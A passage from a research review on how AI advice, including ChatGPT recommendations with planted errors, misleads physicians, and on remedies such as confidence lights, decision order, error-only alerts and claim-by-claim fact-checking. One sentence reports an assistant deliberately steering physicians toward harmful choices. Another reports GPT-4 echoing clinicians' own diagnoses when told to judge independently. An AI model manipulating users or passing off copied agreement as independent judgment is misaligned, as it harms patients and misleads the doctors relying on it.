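### Labels that the outcomes contradicted

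Doctors can also follow an AI that gives no reasons. In two experiments by Vinas and colleagues, 223 doctors treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of each doctor's 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After deciding whether to treat each patient, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

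| | Drug that worked (105 doctors) | Drug that did nothing (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
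| Correct rating on the 0–100 scale | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels made them look correct. The doctors gave the drug to more of the supposedly sensitive patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who noticed only which group was doing better would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, the doctor had to compare only the patients who had received the drug, about 27 in one group and 17 in the other. Those patients recovered equally often on average, but with so few patients, individual doctors would often have seen a difference by chance.

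This excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment. Each doctor treated about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. On average, roughly 8 of the 11 and 13 of the 19 recovered, so the drug made no visible difference. The doctors still rated its effectiveness in these patients at 47 out of 100. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many doctors judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and paid little attention to untreated patients.

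In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability were significantly related to how often they gave the drug. An earlier version of the study, in which internet users read labels that the researchers did not attribute to an AI, produced the same pattern. The label seems to have mattered more than its source, which fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument.

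### Why expertise protects in some experiments and not in others

The cleanest way to test whether experience protects clinicians is to give the same task to people with different amounts of it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

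| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not discover who was vulnerable to wrong ones. The suggestions had no explanations, so the study can't show whether experience also helps against a persuasive argument.

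Years of practice may matter less than knowledge of the particular subject. In the skin study, medical students and physicians with more expertise in skin conditions were less likely to be classed as deferential, a difference about as large as that between physicians and students. Among specialists, experience may make little difference to how much explanations help. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy (2024)* found essentially no correlation between 61 dermatologists' experience and how much they gained from explanations over the AI's predictions alone. However, that study measured overall gain, not resistance to wrong advice.

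Professional training also doesn't automatically help with decisions it doesn't cover. In Adam and colleagues' crisis-hotline experiment, clinicians followed a biased model's recommendations much as other people did. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study had about 12 years of experience on average, but the disease they were asked about was invented, so none of that experience concerned it. Vinas and colleagues add that most doctors learn to follow established classification systems, and that those trained in clinical research might have been readier to test the labels. An October 2026 medRxiv preprint reports that physicians, including senior ones, were also vulnerable to an assistant deliberately steering them towards harmful choices.

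The experiments differ as well in what a reader could use to catch a mistake.

| Experiment | What was wrong | What the reader could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Answer and explanation | The question, with little relevant knowledge |
| Xu and colleagues, laypeople | Diagnosis and its explanation | The photograph and a short lesson on melanoma |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Diagnosis and its explanation | The photograph and medical training |
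| Qazi and colleagues | Parts of the recommendations | The vignette, medical training and reference sources |
| Vinas and colleagues | Label, with no explanation | The recoveries of earlier patients |

In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check the AI's explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, and it would explain why the students who were guessing were so easy to mislead. It fits the physicians in the skin study less well, since the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

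Being able to check a model's advice is not enough if checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had reference sources and an average of 12.5 minutes per case, probably more time than many doctors have in a clinic. Finding a subtle error in a recommendation still requires close reading, which a doctor who consults a model to save time has a reason to skip.

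People who decide before they see the advice have their own answer to compare it with. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants diagnose each photograph alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion from the start and reconsidered after it disappeared. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either experiment. But among physicians who read written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI describes the order as mattering almost as much as who was making the diagnosis, but each of these groups had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

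Other experiments suggest that deciding early helps clinicians resist wrong recommendations but does not guarantee that they will. Mastrianni and colleagues' trauma clinicians had mostly decided early and almost never switched to a wrong recommendation. The dermatology physicians had also decided first, but they gave up 17 of 48 correct answers.

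## Ways of presenting advice that reduce harmful changes

Researchers have tried several remedies, including having doctors decide before they see the advice. Any remedy that makes doctors warier of a model's text may also lead them to ignore it when it is right, so a fall in harmful changes isn't enough to show that a remedy works.

### What a remedy can cost

In the invented experiment with 100 trials, 3% of trials were harmful changes and 17% were helpful ones, so accuracy rose from 46% to 60%. Suppose a warning next to the text halves the harmful changes to 1.5% but also cuts the helpful ones to 14%. In every 1,000 trials, the warning would prevent 15 harmful changes and 30 helpful ones. The net gain in accuracy would fall from 14 points to 12.5, and final accuracy would be 58.5% instead of 60%.

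A hospital might still want the warning if the 15 harmful changes it prevents are more serious than the 30 corrections it loses. Its benefit equals its harm when each error it prevents is, on average, twice as bad as each error it leaves uncorrected. The warning would clearly be worth having if the harmful changes would have stopped treatment for a blood clot in the lung and the lost corrections would only have spared patients an unnecessary blood test, but it would be dangerous if those consequences were reversed.

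The result also depends on how skilled the doctors are. In this example, the warning reduces how often people abandon a correct answer from 6.5% to 3.3%, and how often they correct a wrong one from 31.5% to 25.9%. Among doctors who start with 80% correct, it would prevent 2.6 harmful changes and 1.1 helpful ones per 100 trials, raising their accuracy by 1.5 points. The warning improves accuracy only if doctors start with more than about 63% correct. Researchers who tested it only on students might therefore reject a warning that would help specialists.

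### A traffic light next to the advice

After finding that flawed advice from ChatGPT lowered the scores of trained physicians, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting what they can do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations and randomly chose which physicians saw the nudge.

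The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions, to set their expectations before they read any advice. Below that, they saw a percentage and a colored light rating the specific recommendation. According to the trial's registry page on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% would average 80% and produce a red light.

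Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point difference between physicians given flawed and unchanged advice in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. According to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration, the score depends mostly on the physician's top diagnosis, which earns up to 18 points, while each other item earns at most one. If the maximum score is 30, as the scoring rules seem to imply, the difference between the groups equals one more correct top diagnosis in about every eight cases.

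The abstract gives only the average difference across all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge prevented any helpful changes. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on those cases and a loss of 5 on the other three would give almost the same average. A loss is possible because sound advice gets an orange light unless all three models are completely confident in it, which could make a physician doubt a correct diagnosis.

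The light changes more than the presentation, because it also tells the physician how three models rated the advice. That is new information, and looking again after seeing red is a sensible response to it. Planted errors may be unusually easy for these models to catch, because the researchers changed the text away from what a model would normally conclude. The light would probably catch fewer of the mistakes that ChatGPT produces on its own, since those are conclusions a model did reach, and one of the three rating models is GPT-5.1 itself. The physicians saw the light and the accuracy figure together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

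### Who gives an opinion first

A hospital can also choose whether doctors see the AI's diagnosis before or after committing to their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six vignettes.

The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the vignette into the AI and read its five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the clinician-first group, physicians wrote their answers using conventional resources, then pasted those answers and the vignette into the AI. The AI was supposed to analyze the case independently and then produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each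 diagnosis. Physicians in the AI-first group could ask for this table too.

The scores cover the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Clinician first | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15.0) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

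The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. However, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. That group was also slightly faster, taking about 10.5 minutes per case compared with 11.5.

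These results seem to contradict Columbia DBMI's advice, drawn from the skin study, that doctors should think for themselves first, but the trial provides little evidence about which order would protect doctors from bad advice. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored higher than the physicians did without it. When advice is that good, whatever makes doctors follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores.

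Harmful changes can be counted only in the clinician-first group, where committing to an answer first did not eliminate them. After physicians read the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. Rises outnumbered falls by a little over four to one, which is close to the ratio of helpful to harmful changes in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and with the dermatology physicians.

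The clinician-first order has another weakness, because the physician's answer influenced the AI even though the AI had been instructed to disregard it. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. The AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the clinician-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

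A physician who gets this kind of second opinion may feel reassured when the AI agrees, even though the AI partly copied the physician's answer. The AI is also less likely to suggest a diagnosis that the physician missed. A program could avoid the problem by having the AI analyze only the vignette and hiding the result until the physician has answered. That would be easy to build, but Everett and colleagues did not test it.

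The researchers credit their special instructions for much of the benefit, because an earlier trial with the same vignettes and ordinary GPT-4 found no significant improvement. However, 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. Both groups in the new trial also had access to the comparison table, so the table's contribution is unknown.

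### Advice only when the AI suspects an error

An AI system could show its analysis only when it disagrees with the doctor. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, about half of the harmful changes followed an analysis that had reached the same correct answer as the participant. Withholding analyses that agree with the doctor would prevent these harmful changes and lose few helpful ones, since an AI that agrees with a wrong answer rarely leads anyone to correct it. However, doctors may take the absence of an analysis as approval when the AI has missed their mistake.

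AI Consult, a system in clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health, works roughly this way. It checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal for how serious any problem is. The color rates the clinician's decision, whereas Qazi and colleagues' light rated the AI's advice. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on a study of 39,849 visits, reports that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

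Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial of AI Consult in 16 of these clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The 103 clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and the treatment plan (1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34) appropriate when the clinician had used the system. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

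Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved alerts they had rated as good. In most of these cases, the clinician presumably should have followed the advice more closely. Missed helpful changes were therefore a much bigger problem with these alerts than harmful changes.

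Both studies compared AI Consult with no AI, not with a system that shows its full analysis every time, so it is plausible but unproven that silence prevents harmful changes.

### Checking each claim separately

Another approach is to check the text before the doctor reads it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system that checks answers to questions about cancer treatment. A language model writes an answer using passages from medical guidelines, then splits it into single claims, for example, that a certain drug suits a certain type of breast cancer. For each claim, the system searches the guidelines again for the most relevant passages and labels the claim true or false. It rewrites false claims and rechecks them up to three times, then puts the corrected claims into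 a new answer. A typical answer contained seven claims, each linked to its source.

The hardest test used the cases of 40 real patients whose treatment a group of cancer specialists had discussed. Checking improved the answer in 50% of these cases and made it worse in 7.5%. But the system caught only 46% of the claims that a human evaluator judged to be wrong, and 25% of hallucinations, which are statements that contradict established medical knowledge. A doctor who sees that a program has checked every claim could easily assume that far fewer errors remain than actually do.

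Vladika and colleagues evaluated the answers but not their effect on doctors' decisions. Splitting recommendations into separately checked claims has reportedly raised clinicians' trust from 27% to 67%, but this doesn't show that clinicians made better decisions. A recommendation can reach a wrong conclusion even when every claim in it is true, as in the misleading explanations Teng and colleagues gave to students. If trust rises equally for right and wrong recommendations, doctors accept more of both.

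In the dermatology experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the physician's first answer was wrong and the system's was right in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48. Physicians finished with 82.6% of decisions correct and made 23 harmful changes, in which they gave up a correct answer. Adopting every answer the system gave would have raised accuracy to 87.5% but more than doubled the harmful changes, to 48.

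A better test of claim-checking would give doctors both right and wrong recommendations, with and without the checked claims, and count how often they changed their decisions from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Clinicians' own impressions can't replace such a test. In Everett and colleagues' trial, at least 96% of physicians in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. This included the clinician-first group, even though some of its answers had become worse.

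### Proposals that still need a trial

Everett and colleagues suggest that future systems should report how confident they are, so that physicians can weigh it against their own confidence. This seems sensible but could backfire, as high confidence scores did in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment. Another common suggestion is to show alternative diagnoses, but ranked lists did not clearly help radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. A list might work better if it also explained which finding would favor each alternative, but this would need to be tested.

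Trials of descriptive flags and step-by-step reasoning have had mixed results. Nobody appears to have tested the most direct remedy for slanted wording, which is to rewrite a model's text in neutral language before a clinician reads it. Rewriting could make a phrase like "undiagnosed hearing loss" less alarming, but it could also weaken a warning that the doctor needed. Cheng and colleagues' rewriting, for example, described a sign that settles a diagnosis as merely typical of it. A trial would therefore have to include patients for whom the alarming version is right.
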